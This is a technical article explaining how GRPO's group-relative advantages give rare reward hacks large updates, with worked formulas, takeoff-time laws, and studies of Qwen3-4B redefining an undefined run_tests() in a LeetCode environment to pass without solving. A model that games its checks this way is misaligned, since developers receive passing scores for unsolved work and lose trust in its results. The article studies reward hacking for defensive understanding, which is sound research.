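# How group-relative training amplifies rare reward hacks in reasoning models

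## How group-relative training turns pass or fail into an update

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate working before answering. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the check is mechanical, such as a set of unit tests for a program or a comparison with a known numerical answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts.

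An attempt can pass a mechanical check without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Training reinforces such an attempt just as it reinforces real work, because the optimiser receives only the score. Hacks that almost never occur at the start of training can make up a large share of a model's answers by the end, partly because of the group comparison.

### Sampling and scoring one group

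*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) released a coding environment that works well as a running example. Its tasks come from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and the model in training is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the same kind of environment and prints one of the prompts. The model gets an array of three whole numbers and must find the largest number it can make by joining their binary forms end to end in some order. For 1, 2 and 3, the best order is 3, 1, 2, which gives 11110, or 30. The prompt includes a few lines of starter code and a note that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but it doesn't show that function.

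A training step begins with the model sampling G complete answers, called rollouts, to this prompt. The G rollouts for one problem form a group. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used sixteen problems per step and sixteen rollouts per problem, or 256 programs per update. The programs in a group differ because the model draws each token (a word or a fragment of one) at random from a probability distribution. Together, these token probabilities define a distribution over whole answers, called the policy, which training changes.

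The verifier, an automatic check, then gives each rollout its reward. Deng and colleagues report that in the LeetCode environment, code receives 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the check, so each program receives 3.5, 0.5 or nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, stress that GRPO works only with the verifier's list of rewards and does not itself judge correctness.

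### From rewards to advantages

Write x for the problem, y for a rollout, R(y) for its reward and π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y in response to x. Training tries to raise J, the expected reward. Computing the gradient of J directly would mean summing over every program the model could possibly write. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the usual way round this. Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient is itself an average over answers that the model samples:

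∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is a direction in the model's parameter space, and a small step along it makes the answer y more likely. The rule is to sample some answers, multiply each answer's direction by its reward, and step along the average.

In this raw form the rule is noisy. No reward in the LeetCode environment is below zero, and a program that compiles but gets the puzzle wrong still earns 0.5, so the update pushes the model towards that program. The part of the push that all answers share would cancel over a very large sample, since a model cannot make every answer more likely at once, but it does not cancel over sixteen rollouts. Subtracting a baseline from each reward, ideally the model's average reward on that problem, reduces this noise. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for a rollout that did better than expected and negative for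 one that did worse.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) explains why the subtraction doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is 0, so the subtracted term averages to zero. The subtraction also reduces the update's variance.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average reward of the group. It dropped the critic partly because a critic is typically about as large as the policy, which adds heavily to memory and computation. A critic is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward usually arrives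 only at the last one. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and scored them with a learned reward model, whereas the coding experiments above use tests.

For a group with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

In words, this is how far the rollout's reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. The parameters θ then move by

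θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where η is the learning rate, and the optimiser averages over all the problems in the batch. Full implementations also limit how far one step can move the policy, and many charge a cost for drifting away from a reference model. Neither addition alters the advantages themselves.

Suppose that four of the sixteen programs pass and the other twelve compile but fail. The group's mean reward is 1.25 and its standard deviation about 1.30, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The point values have dropped out. A verifier that paid 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail would produce the same two advantages, because the division removes the scale, and only the number of passes matters. (Some code, including that of Li and colleagues, uses G − 1 in place of G inside the standard deviation, which gives +1.68 and −0.56.)

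The proof that a baseline is harmless requires the baseline not to depend on the answer being evaluated, but the group mean includes that answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick show that this is not a problem, because subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the *other* rollouts and multiplying by (G − 1)/G, a constant that can be absorbed into the learning rate. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the objective that training maximizes. Some variants of GRPO leave out this division and use the centred advantage, rᵢ − mean(r).

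The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If every rollout fails or every rollout passes, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that step. When the model passes a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts has identical rewards with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem that the model passes 1% of the time, all sixteen rollouts in a group fail about 85% of the time. On Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with identical rewards at 44% for groups of eight.

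When a group contains both passing and failing rollouts, the direction of the update is the average of ∇ log π over the passing rollouts minus the average over the failing ones, and nothing else about the problem affects it. The update moves the model towards whatever the passing answers have in common and away from whatever the failing answers have in common.

### Passing without solving

The prompt in the running example mentions run_tests() without defining it, and the model can write its own function with that name. If it does, the grader runs the model's version.

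Three imaginary rollouts for the binary puzzle illustrate possible outcomes. The first program tries all six orders of the three numbers and returns the largest result. It earns 3.5 and is a genuine solution, meaning a rollout that passes the verifier and solves the intended task. The second program joins the numbers from largest to smallest, which seems plausible but turns 1, 2 and 3 into 11101, or 29. It fails and earns 0.5. The third program returns 0 for every input and defines a run_tests() that contains no tests. The grader calls the function, no error occurs, and the program earns 3.5. This is an exploit, or hack, meaning a rollout that passes the verifier without solving the intended task.

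The exploit and the genuine solution receive the same reward. Telling them apart takes a second, stronger check, which in this environment is LeetCode's own test suite for the problem. Li and colleagues count a rollout as correct if it passes both checks, a hack if it passes only the weak check, and a failure if it fails the weak check. For measurement, they run the strong check on every rollout, even in training runs where its result doesn't affect the reward. The hack rate at a training step is the share of that step's rollouts that are hacks.

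Studies define a hack differently, and the choice of definition can nearly double the figure. Deng and colleagues use a wider definition. They count a rollout as a hack if its run_tests() passes while the code fails the real tests, if it contains a harmful run_tests() that did not earn a pass, or if it contains a harmful run_tests() alongside code that solves the problem. A run_tests() is harmful if it accepts a placeholder that returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real test suite.

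Strict and loose counts of hacking can differ widely. In Li and colleagues' data, 53.40% of rollouts in the last ten steps of one run without countermeasures were hacks by the strict count, while 98.28% met the loose criterion of defining their own test function. Most of the difference comes from correct programs that also defined their own run_tests(), which made up 36.95% of all rollouts. The remaining 8% or so defined the function but still failed. Li and colleagues point out that a home-made test function is a visible property of the program and doesn't prove intent. The strict count is therefore the safer measure of how often cheating earned a reward, while the loose count is the better guide to how far the habit has spread.

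### One advantage for the whole rollout

Those correct programs contain superfluous test functions because of how GRPO assigns credit. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, and GRPO multiplies every term by the same advantage. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, explains that a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end of the answer, every token in the rollout has the same advantage. If one good step in the middle of an answer earned the reward, the preamble and the filler receive as much credit as that step.

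In the program that returns 0 and replaces the tests, the import lines, class header, useless method, comments and empty run_tests() all receive the same positive advantage, so the advantage doesn't identify which lines implement the cheat.

Comparing rollouts recovers some of the missing information. If all sixteen programs open with the same class header, the pushes on those shared tokens cancel or nearly cancel, because the advantages sum to zero. The remaining update favours whatever sets the passing programs apart from the failing ones. Incidental features tend to average out when several varied programs pass, but when only one passes, the update favours everything peculiar to it, including both the empty test function and the worthless method.

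The same arithmetic explains how training can reinforce tampering even in rollouts that would have passed without it. A program that solves the puzzle and also redefines run_tests() has a positive advantage whenever some other rollouts in its group fail, and the update reinforces the redefinition along with the solution. Li and colleagues credit the team that built the environment with observing that such answers reinforce the habit.

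Suppose a problem is too hard for the model. Fifteen of the sixteen rollouts are genuine attempts that fail, and the sixteenth is an exploit that returns 0 and supplies its own tests. If all sixteen had failed, the group would have contributed nothing to the update. But the verifier passes the exploit, which then receives the largest advantage possible in a group of sixteen. Because it is the only passing answer, it is also the "average passing answer" towards which the update moves the model.

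## The advantage a lone success receives

With pass/fail rewards, the size of that push depends on only two numbers: the group size G and the number of passing rollouts, k. Suppose each passing rollout earns a and each failing one earns b. The group's mean is b + (a − b)k/G. A passing rollout therefore lies (a − b)(G − k)/G above the mean, and a failing one lies (a − b)k/G below it. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1, is

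(a − b) · √( k(G − k) / (G(G − 1)) )

Dividing each deviation by this quantity gives the formula that Li and colleagues derive for a pass, and its counterpart for a failure:

A(pass) = √( (G − 1)(G − k) / (Gk) )

A(fail) = −√( (G − 1)k / (G(G − k)) )

The rewards a and b cancel out. Code that uses the population standard deviation, which divides by G, produces values slightly larger in magnitude: √((G − k)/k) for a pass and −√(k/(G − k)) for a failure. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) uses this version.

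A lone success (k = 1) receives an advantage of (G − 1)/√G with the sample standard deviation and √(G − 1) with the population standard deviation.

| Group size G | Lone success (sample) | Lone success (population) | Each failure beside it (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.47 | 2.65 | −0.35 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.87 | −0.25 |
| 64 | 7.88 | 7.94 | −0.13 |

Quadrupling the group size roughly doubles the lone success's advantage. But the optimiser averages over the G rollouts, so the success's weight in the update is its advantage divided by G, which is 0.31 in a group of eight, 0.23 in a group of sixteen and 0.12 in a group of 64. A larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit but gives it less weight.

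### A group of sixteen

The figures from here on use the sample standard deviation unless stated otherwise. In a group with one pass worth 1 and fifteen failures worth 0, the mean is 0.0625, so the pass lies 0.9375 above it and each failure 0.0625 below. The squared deviations add up to 0.9375. Dividing by 15 gives a variance of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The pass gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.25 = 3.75, and each failure gets −0.25.

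Other pass counts give the following values.

| Passing rollouts k | Each pass | Each failure | All passes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 | −0.37 | 5.12 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 | 6.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |

The same exploit, with the same reward, gets an advantage of 3.75 on a problem where every other rollout fails, 0.97 where seven others pass, and 0.25 where fourteen others pass. The table is symmetrical, so if fifteen rollouts pass by exploiting the check and an honest sixteenth attempt fails, that attempt gets −3.75.

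The formula does not use the content of a rollout. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about lucky guesses. On a question with four options, sixteen random guesses would produce four correct answers on average. A group with only one correct answer has done worse than that, but in the paper's population version of the formula the correct answer gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. This is nearly four times what a correct answer gets in an evenly split group. The paper also reports that guessing can earn reward on supposedly open-ended mathematics. In a training set of about 7,400 problems, 56% had answers from a small set, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100, and a program that always answered "2" would score 2.69%.

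### Why 3.75 is the ceiling

No rollout in a group of sixteen can get more than 3.75, whatever the rewards are. Suppose a rollout lies d above the group's mean. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the other G − 1 deviations must total −d. Their squares add up to the smallest possible amount when each is −d/(G − 1), and that amount is d²/(G − 1). The squared deviations of the whole group therefore total at least

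d² + d²/(G − 1) = d²G/(G − 1)

Dividing by G − 1 and taking the square root shows that the standard deviation is at least d√G/(G − 1). The advantage is d divided by the standard deviation, so it can't exceed (G − 1)/√G. Li and colleagues prove that, for any set of rewards, every advantage lies between −(G − 1)/√G and (G − 1)/√G.

A rollout above the mean reaches the bound only if all the others have the same reward, as when one rollout passes and the rest fail identically. Increasing the reward for a pass doesn't raise the advantage further, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

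### Strong for one rollout, modest for the group

It is tempting to conclude that lone successes dominate training. The last column of the table for sixteen rollouts shows otherwise. The positive advantages of a group add up to

k · A(pass) = √( (G − 1)k(G − k) / G )

which is largest when half the rollouts pass. At G = 16 the total is 7.75 for an even split and 3.75 for a lone success. Bay and Yearick express the same fact through the update itself. With the population standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G multiplies the contrast between passing and failing rollouts. This multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and 0.24 for one pass in sixteen.

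Suppose a batch has sixteen problems with sixteen rollouts each. In six groups the rewards are identical, in nine groups eight rollouts pass, and in one group a single exploit passes. The exploit is one of 73 passing rollouts with a non-zero advantage, or 1.4% of them, but it receives 5.1% of the positive advantage in the batch, almost four times its share by number. The other 72 receive the remaining 95%, so an exploit can take over only if it is reinforced over many steps or many problems.

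Adding up advantages understates how much a lone success concentrates the update on a single program. Squared advantages measure this concentration. They sum to 15 in any group of sixteen with mixed rewards. A lone success accounts for 94% of that sum, and each pass in an evenly split group accounts for 6%. If the sixteen programs' directions in parameter space were equally long and at right angles to one another, the two updates would have the same length. Real programs for one problem share much of their text, so their directions are not at right angles, but the update from a lone success is still far more specific to one program than the update from an even split.

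### Groups that carry no signal

In real training, a large share of groups have all-zero advantages because every rollout passes or every rollout fails. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained two small Qwen3 models with ordinary GRPO in groups of eight and counted the groups with mixed rewards. On mathematics, 45.8% of groups were mixed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On logic puzzles, the shares were 37.2% and 42.8%. Zero-advantage groups are mostly all-fail on hard problem sets, and many are all-pass late in training. Larger groups reduce this waste only up to a point. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that the wasted share falls from 44% with groups of eight to 32% with groups of sixteen and 17% with groups of 64.

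A model can still change when the advantage is zero, because many implementations also apply a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from a reference model. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it could not solve. The reward stayed at zero throughout, so only the KL penalty affected the model, which soon converged on outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suggest that short answers receive a smaller penalty.

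Suppose the model can't solve a problem honestly but produces an exploit once in a thousand attempts. A group of sixteen attempts contains an exploit about 1.6% of the time. In the other 98.4% of groups, every advantage is zero, so the failures do nothing to make the exploit less likely or an honest solution more likely. Whenever the problem contributes to an update, the update favors the exploit over the failed attempts. On an easier problem, where seven genuine solutions pass alongside the exploit, the exploit gets an advantage of 0.97, while the genuine solutions get a combined advantage of 6.78.

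Measurements from the LeetCode environment are consistent with this. Li and colleagues started from a model that hacked in about a quarter of its rollouts, and they used pass counts to choose which groups to audit. During the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the passes they checked in the groups with the fewest passes were hacks, depending on the random seed, compared with 44% to 46% in groups taken in random order. Hacks therefore received a disproportionate share of the large advantages, although a substantial minority of the passes in the groups with the fewest passes were genuine.

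### Discarding groups and sampling again

Many training systems discard groups that carry no training signal. The best-known example is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. It samples sixteen answers to each problem, drops every problem on which all of them pass or all of them fail, and draws further problems until the batch is full. The dropped groups have zero advantage, so keeping them would shrink the batch's average gradient and make it noisier. Adding dynamic sampling to the rest of the recipe raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

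The filter doesn't change the advantages within the groups it keeps, so a lone success in a group of sixteen still gets an advantage of 3.75. Its weight in the update rises because the average no longer includes groups whose advantages are all zero. In the batch described above, ten of the sixteen groups had mixed rewards. Replacing the other six with similar mixed groups multiplies the expected number of lone exploits per update by 1.6. If only 37.2% of groups had mixed rewards, the share Ellison and colleagues measured for the smaller model on logic puzzles, the factor would be 2.7.

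Evenly split groups gain by the same factor, so the exploit's share of the positive advantage stays at 5.1%. The optimiser may also cancel part of the increase. AdamW, which *DAPO* used, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it offsets a uniform change in that size.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, describe the filter's effect differently, by calculating how the *expected* advantage changes when only mixed groups count. The filter multiplies it by 1/(1 − pᴳ⁻¹) for passing rollouts and by 1/(1 − (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹) for failing ones, where p is the probability of passing. With p = 0.1 and G = 16, these factors are about 1.00 and 1.26. They conclude that, on hard problems, filtering teaches the model to avoid observed failures instead of building on rare successes. The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The average for failures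 rises only because it no longer includes the zeros from all-fail groups. Within every surviving group, the advantages still sum to zero.

The proposed remedy changes this balance by doubling the advantage of every passing rollout in a group where fewer than half pass. A lone success in a group of sixteen then receives an advantage of about 7.5, twice the maximum under ordinary GRPO. On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by about five percentage points over the best competing method. Mathematics problems with a known final answer offer few ways to cheat, but on a hackable task the same rule would double the advantage of a rare exploit.

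The filter matters less for finding exploits than what the system does after a failed group. *DAPO* moves on to another problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) observes that very hard problems then nearly always drop out, and training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. A rare exploit on a hard problem enters the batch only if it appears among the sixteen rollouts. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, uses the same strategy with twelve candidate problems for every place in the batch, which gives rare exploits many more chances per update.

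A system could instead keep sampling the same problem until it has at least one pass and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, or about ten when p = 0.1. If the only way to pass is an exploit that occurs once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 1,000 rollouts, and sampling ends only when the model finds the exploit. *Reinforce-Ada* similarly gives harder problems more samples, which helps the model find rare exploits as well as rare genuine solutions.

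Resampling also makes training curves harder to compare. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that published step counts for such runs usually count updates, but there can be several times as many sampling rounds as updates, for example five times as many. A hack rate that climbs within a few dozen steps may therefore reflect far more attempts than the step count suggests.

### Format bonuses and partial credit

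The formulas above assume two reward values. The LeetCode environment has three: 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for compiling and 0 otherwise. If all fifteen failures compile, the lone exploit gets an advantage of 3.75, as before. If five of them don't compile, the exploit gets 3.59, the ten compiling failures get −0.04 each and the other five get −0.64 each. If eight don't compile, the exploit still gets 3.59, while the seven failures that compile get a slightly positive advantage of 0.07 each. When some failures don't compile, the exploit's advantage falls only slightly, and those programs receive most of the negative advantage.

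The format bonus has a larger effect on groups in which nothing passes. If one program out of sixteen compiles and none passes, that program gets a reward of 0.5, the others get 0, and the program that compiles receives the full advantage of 3.75. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone half-point bonus the same advantage as a lone pass worth 3.5 points. A group in which every program fails can therefore still provide a training signal, though only about compiling. *DAPO* filters groups only by whether answers are correct and would drop this one, whereas a filter on differences in total reward would keep it.

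Graded rewards reduce the lone success's advantage considerably more. Suppose a verifier rewards the fraction of tests passed, and an exploit scores 1 while five honest attempts score 0.8, five score 0.4 and five score 0. The exploit's advantage is then 1.57 instead of 3.75, and each of the best honest attempts gets 1.01. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) states that with continuous or partial-credit rewards, the closed forms no longer hold and the rarer outcome in a group does not necessarily have the larger advantage. If every honest attempt scores 0, however, partial credit makes no difference and the exploit's advantage is again 3.75.

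## From one large advantage to a growing share of the policy

A rare exploit spreads through a feedback loop. When the model samples the exploit, the update makes it slightly more likely, so the model samples it more often and later updates reinforce it further. The speed of the loop depends on how often the exploit appears at the start and on how the strength of this reinforcement changes as the exploit becomes more common.

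### Waiting for the first exploit

If each rollout contains an exploit with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. The same formula gives the probability for a whole training step when G is replaced by the number of rollouts in that step.

Suppose that 0.09% of a model's rollouts are exploits and that each step has 256 rollouts, in sixteen groups of sixteen. Each group then has a 1.4% chance of containing an exploit, and each step has a 21% chance. Exploits average 0.23 per step, or about one every four steps. More than 99% of the groups that contain an exploit contain exactly one, so if the model never solves these problems honestly, nearly every early exploit receives the maximum advantage of 3.75.

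How soon a run finds its first exploit depends heavily on luck. About one run in five would find one at the first step, and one in ten would go ten steps without finding any.

Suppose that each exploit the model samples doubles the exploit's rate on all the problems. On average, the first doubling takes 4.3 steps, the second 2.2 and the third 1.1. After four doublings, the rate is 1.4%, and a typical step contains three or four exploits. About half of the time needed to reach that rate passes before the first exploit. The factor of two is arbitrary, but the intervals would also shorten with any other increase, because training reinforces a behaviour twice as often when it is twice as common.

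### Growth in a model with two behaviours

A growth law is easiest to derive for a model that can do only two things, exploit the verifier or fail. Bay and Yearick make the same simplification, with passing and failing as the two outcomes. A single parameter θ, the logit, sets the probability p of an exploit through θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 2.7. The direction ∇ log π from the policy-gradient rule becomes a single number, 1 − p for an exploit and −p for a failure.

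In a large group, the group mean is close to p. With centred advantages, an exploit therefore has probability p, advantage 1 − p and direction 1 − p. A failure has probability 1 − p, advantage −p and direction −p. The average update to the logit is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A small change in the logit changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the exploit's probability grows at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

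where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. While the exploit is rare, growth is roughly proportional to p². One factor of p is there because the model seldom samples the exploit. The other is there because a push on the logit raises a small probability by a percentage of itself, which is a tiny amount in absolute terms.

Exact standard-deviation normalization divides the average update by √(p(1 − p)), the true standard deviation of a pass/fail reward with pass probability p. A newer method, MaxRL, divides by the group mean, which is close to p. The documentation for Prime Intellect's open-source training software, which supports MaxRL, describes it as weighting hard examples roughly in proportion to 1/p.

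The takeoff time is how long the exploit's probability takes to rise from p₀ to one half, which we get by integrating each growth law. If u = (1 − p₀)/p₀ is the initial odds against the exploit, the takeoff time is u − 1/u + 2 ln u with centred advantages, 2(√u − 1/√u) with exact normalization, and ln u + 1 − 1/u with division by the mean. As p₀ shrinks, these times grow like 1/p₀, 2/√p₀ and ln(1/p₀), respectively.

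| Centred reward divided by | Growth dp/dt | Takeoff scales as | From 10% | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p²(1 − p)² | 1/p₀ | 13.3 | 108 | 1,013 |
| Standard deviation | [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | 2/√p₀ | 5.3 | 19.7 | 63 |
| Mean | p(1 − p)² | ln(1/p₀) | 3.1 | 5.6 | 7.9 |

The times are in units of t. Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column, because a developer would tune the learning rate separately for each rule. Lowering the initial hack rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the time to takeoff by about nine with centred advantages and by about three with exact normalization. With division by the mean, the same change adds only 2.3 units.

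Under the centred law, an exploit that starts at 0.1% needs 1,013 units to reach 50%, and 905 of those pass before it reaches 1%. A plot of the hack rate would look flat for nine-tenths of the time and then rise sharply, although the same law governs growth throughout. A sudden rise in a hack rate is therefore poor evidence that the model has just discovered something.

### The objective behind each rule

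These growth laws correspond to different objectives. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), Davis and Recht study rules that weight each rollout using only its own pass/fail reward and the number of other rollouts that pass. They prove that the average update under any such rule is the gradient of some function h(p), where p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer.

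For the plain policy gradient, h(p) is p itself. For GRPO it is close to 2 arcsin √p. For rejection sampling, which averages the directions of the passing rollouts and ignores the failures, it is close to log p. Division by the mean belongs with log p too. In the two-behaviour model, one formula covers all the cases:

dp/dt = h′(p) · p²(1 − p)²

The slope h′(p) measures how fast the objective rises as p increases. At p = 0.1%, the slope is 1 for the plain objective, about 32 for the arcsine and 1,000 for the logarithm. At p = 50%, the slopes are 1, 2 and 2, so the objectives differ far more for rare behaviours than for common ones.

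All three functions are highest when the model always passes, so with a flexible enough model the choice of h doesn't change the best possible policy. Davis and Recht conclude that choosing between GRPO and the plain policy gradient is like choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, and they see no reason to prefer any h to p. That is a fair conclusion about training that runs for long enough, but real runs stop after a fixed number of steps. In that time, a rule whose h is steep near zero can make an exploit dominant that would otherwise have stayed rare. Davis and Recht write of "correct" answers, but their proof uses only the verifier's label, so it applies equally to exploits.

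In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) interpret division by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. They prove, for a simplified policy with one correct answer per question, that the objective curves less where the reward varies less, which makes a larger step safe. The reward varies little on a problem that the model almost always fails, so the same argument that justifies large steps towards a rare correct answer also justifies equally large steps towards a rare exploit.

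Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with a KL penalty and no clipping, treating training as a series of rounds. Each round finds the best policy for the current advantages, with β as the weight of the KL penalty. After a round, the odds of passing equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(βs)), where s is essentially the standard deviation of the reward under the previous round's policy. This multiplier is always greater than 1, so if the pass rate settles, it settles above its starting value. Mroueh calls this result success amplification.

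When passes are rare, s is small and the multiplier is very large. With a starting rate of 0.1% and β = 5, the first round raises the pass rate to about 35%. This makes s much larger, so the multiplier in the second round is much smaller. Because each round starts again from the reference model's odds, the pass rate drops to about 0.15%. Mroueh's plot for these values shows that the pass rate does not settle. The theorem guarantees amplification at any stable point, but it does not guarantee that training reaches one.

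If the reference model never passes, the success rate stays at zero under the formula. Mroueh trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate hardly changed on questions where it was measured as zero before training. But each measurement used only 50 samples, which would miss a behaviour with a true rate of 1% 60% of the time. Some of those questions may have started with a small positive success rate that grew too slowly for the change to show.

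### Why small groups weaken normalization

The 2/√p₀ law assumes that a group's standard deviation is close to the true one, which is false for rare exploits. At p = 0.1%, the true standard deviation is 0.032, but a group of sixteen pass/fail rewards has a standard deviation of either zero or at least 0.25.

When p is far below 1/G, nearly every group with mixed rewards has a single pass, so the standard deviation of its rewards is 1/√G. Dividing by this multiplies the centred update by √G, which is 4 in groups of 16 and 8 in groups of 64. The multiplier doesn't depend on p, so it is the same for an exploit that is ten times rarer. Growth is again proportional to p², and takeoff time scales as 1/p₀, until p approaches 1/G.

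Bay and Yearick give an exact sum for the average normalized update in a group of any size. With their sum for groups of sixteen, the growth law gives takeoff times of about 33 units for an exploit that starts at 1% and 270 for one that starts at 0.1%, whereas exact normalization gives 19.7 and 63. With groups of sixteen, making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the takeoff time by about eight, close to the factor of nine under the centred law.

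Normalization still speeds up early training considerably. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own logit, for 150 steps in groups of eight. The initially hardest quarter of the problems reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with normalization and 0.88 without it.

Dividing by the mean is similarly limited. A group with one pass has a mean of 1/G, so the division multiplies the centred update by only G. The logarithmic takeoff law likewise holds only for exploits that appear in most groups.

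The factor of √G also makes exploits grow faster on average when a developer enlarges the groups. Suppose the groups grow from 16 rollouts to 64 while the number of problems per step stays the same, so the model samples four times as many exploits per step. With centred advantages, each exploit has about a quarter of its former weight in the update, so average growth hardly changes. With normalization, each has about half its former weight, so average growth doubles.

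Deng and colleagues used GRPO with 16 to 64 rollouts per problem and found that more rollouts can make hacking start earlier. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks by their wide definition. They attribute the earlier onset to a greater chance of discovering a rare hack. In the two-behaviour model, discovery alone would not speed up average growth, so normalization probably also contributes.

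### A test with planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests on a small scale how takeoff depends on the starting rate. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward if the story contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. This artificial exploit suits an experiment because the researchers could measure its frequency before training and a simple text search detects it without error.

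Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. The researchers picked the words by trial and error to cover a range of starting frequencies. A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84% of the stories and so had no takeoff to measure.

The last three columns below give the predictions of the growth laws, with each law scaled to match the 11 steps observed for "forgotten".

| Word | Starting frequency | Observed steps to 50% | Centred | Exact normalization | Division by mean |
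|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 | 17 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 | 21 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 218 | 62 | 22 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 431 | 88 | 24 |

Rarer words took longer, as every law predicts. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. Exact normalization gives the closest predictions overall, but the match is probably a coincidence. *Systematic Reward Hacking* doesn't name its estimator. *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, a guide to Prime Intellect's training software, gives the centred advantage as the default. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a much larger model from the company, also uses centred advantages. If the keyword runs did too, the relevant column has the worst predictions.

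Group size is another reason for doubt. An example configuration from Prime Intellect uses a batch of 128 and eight rollouts per problem. In groups of eight, the four rarest words would all start well below 1/G, and normalization would have multiplied their early updates by only about 2.8.

No single law fits the whole range. Each halving of the starting frequency added about three steps from "forgotten" to "midnight" and about fifteen from "midnight" to "ocean", and a single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" added more than 55. Each halving added more steps as the words got rarer, except between "ocean" and "copper", which took almost the same time. Prime Intellect is therefore wrong to describe the relationship as log-linear above a frequency of about 1% and "flatter" below it. Its explanation that the search for the word takes up most of the time below 1% is plausible, since "Tuesday"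 would at first appear only once every five steps.

The starting frequencies are uncertain. The five percentages in the table correspond to 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 appearances in 640 stories (five batches). If those are the actual counts, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%, and the counts are too small to rank the three rarest words reliably.

Prime Intellect lists one run for each word, and takeoff times vary between identical runs. Deng and colleagues measured this variation in their coding environment by training ten times with each of eight settings. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 24%. Single runs would vary more, so a one-step difference between "ocean" and "copper" is not meaningful.

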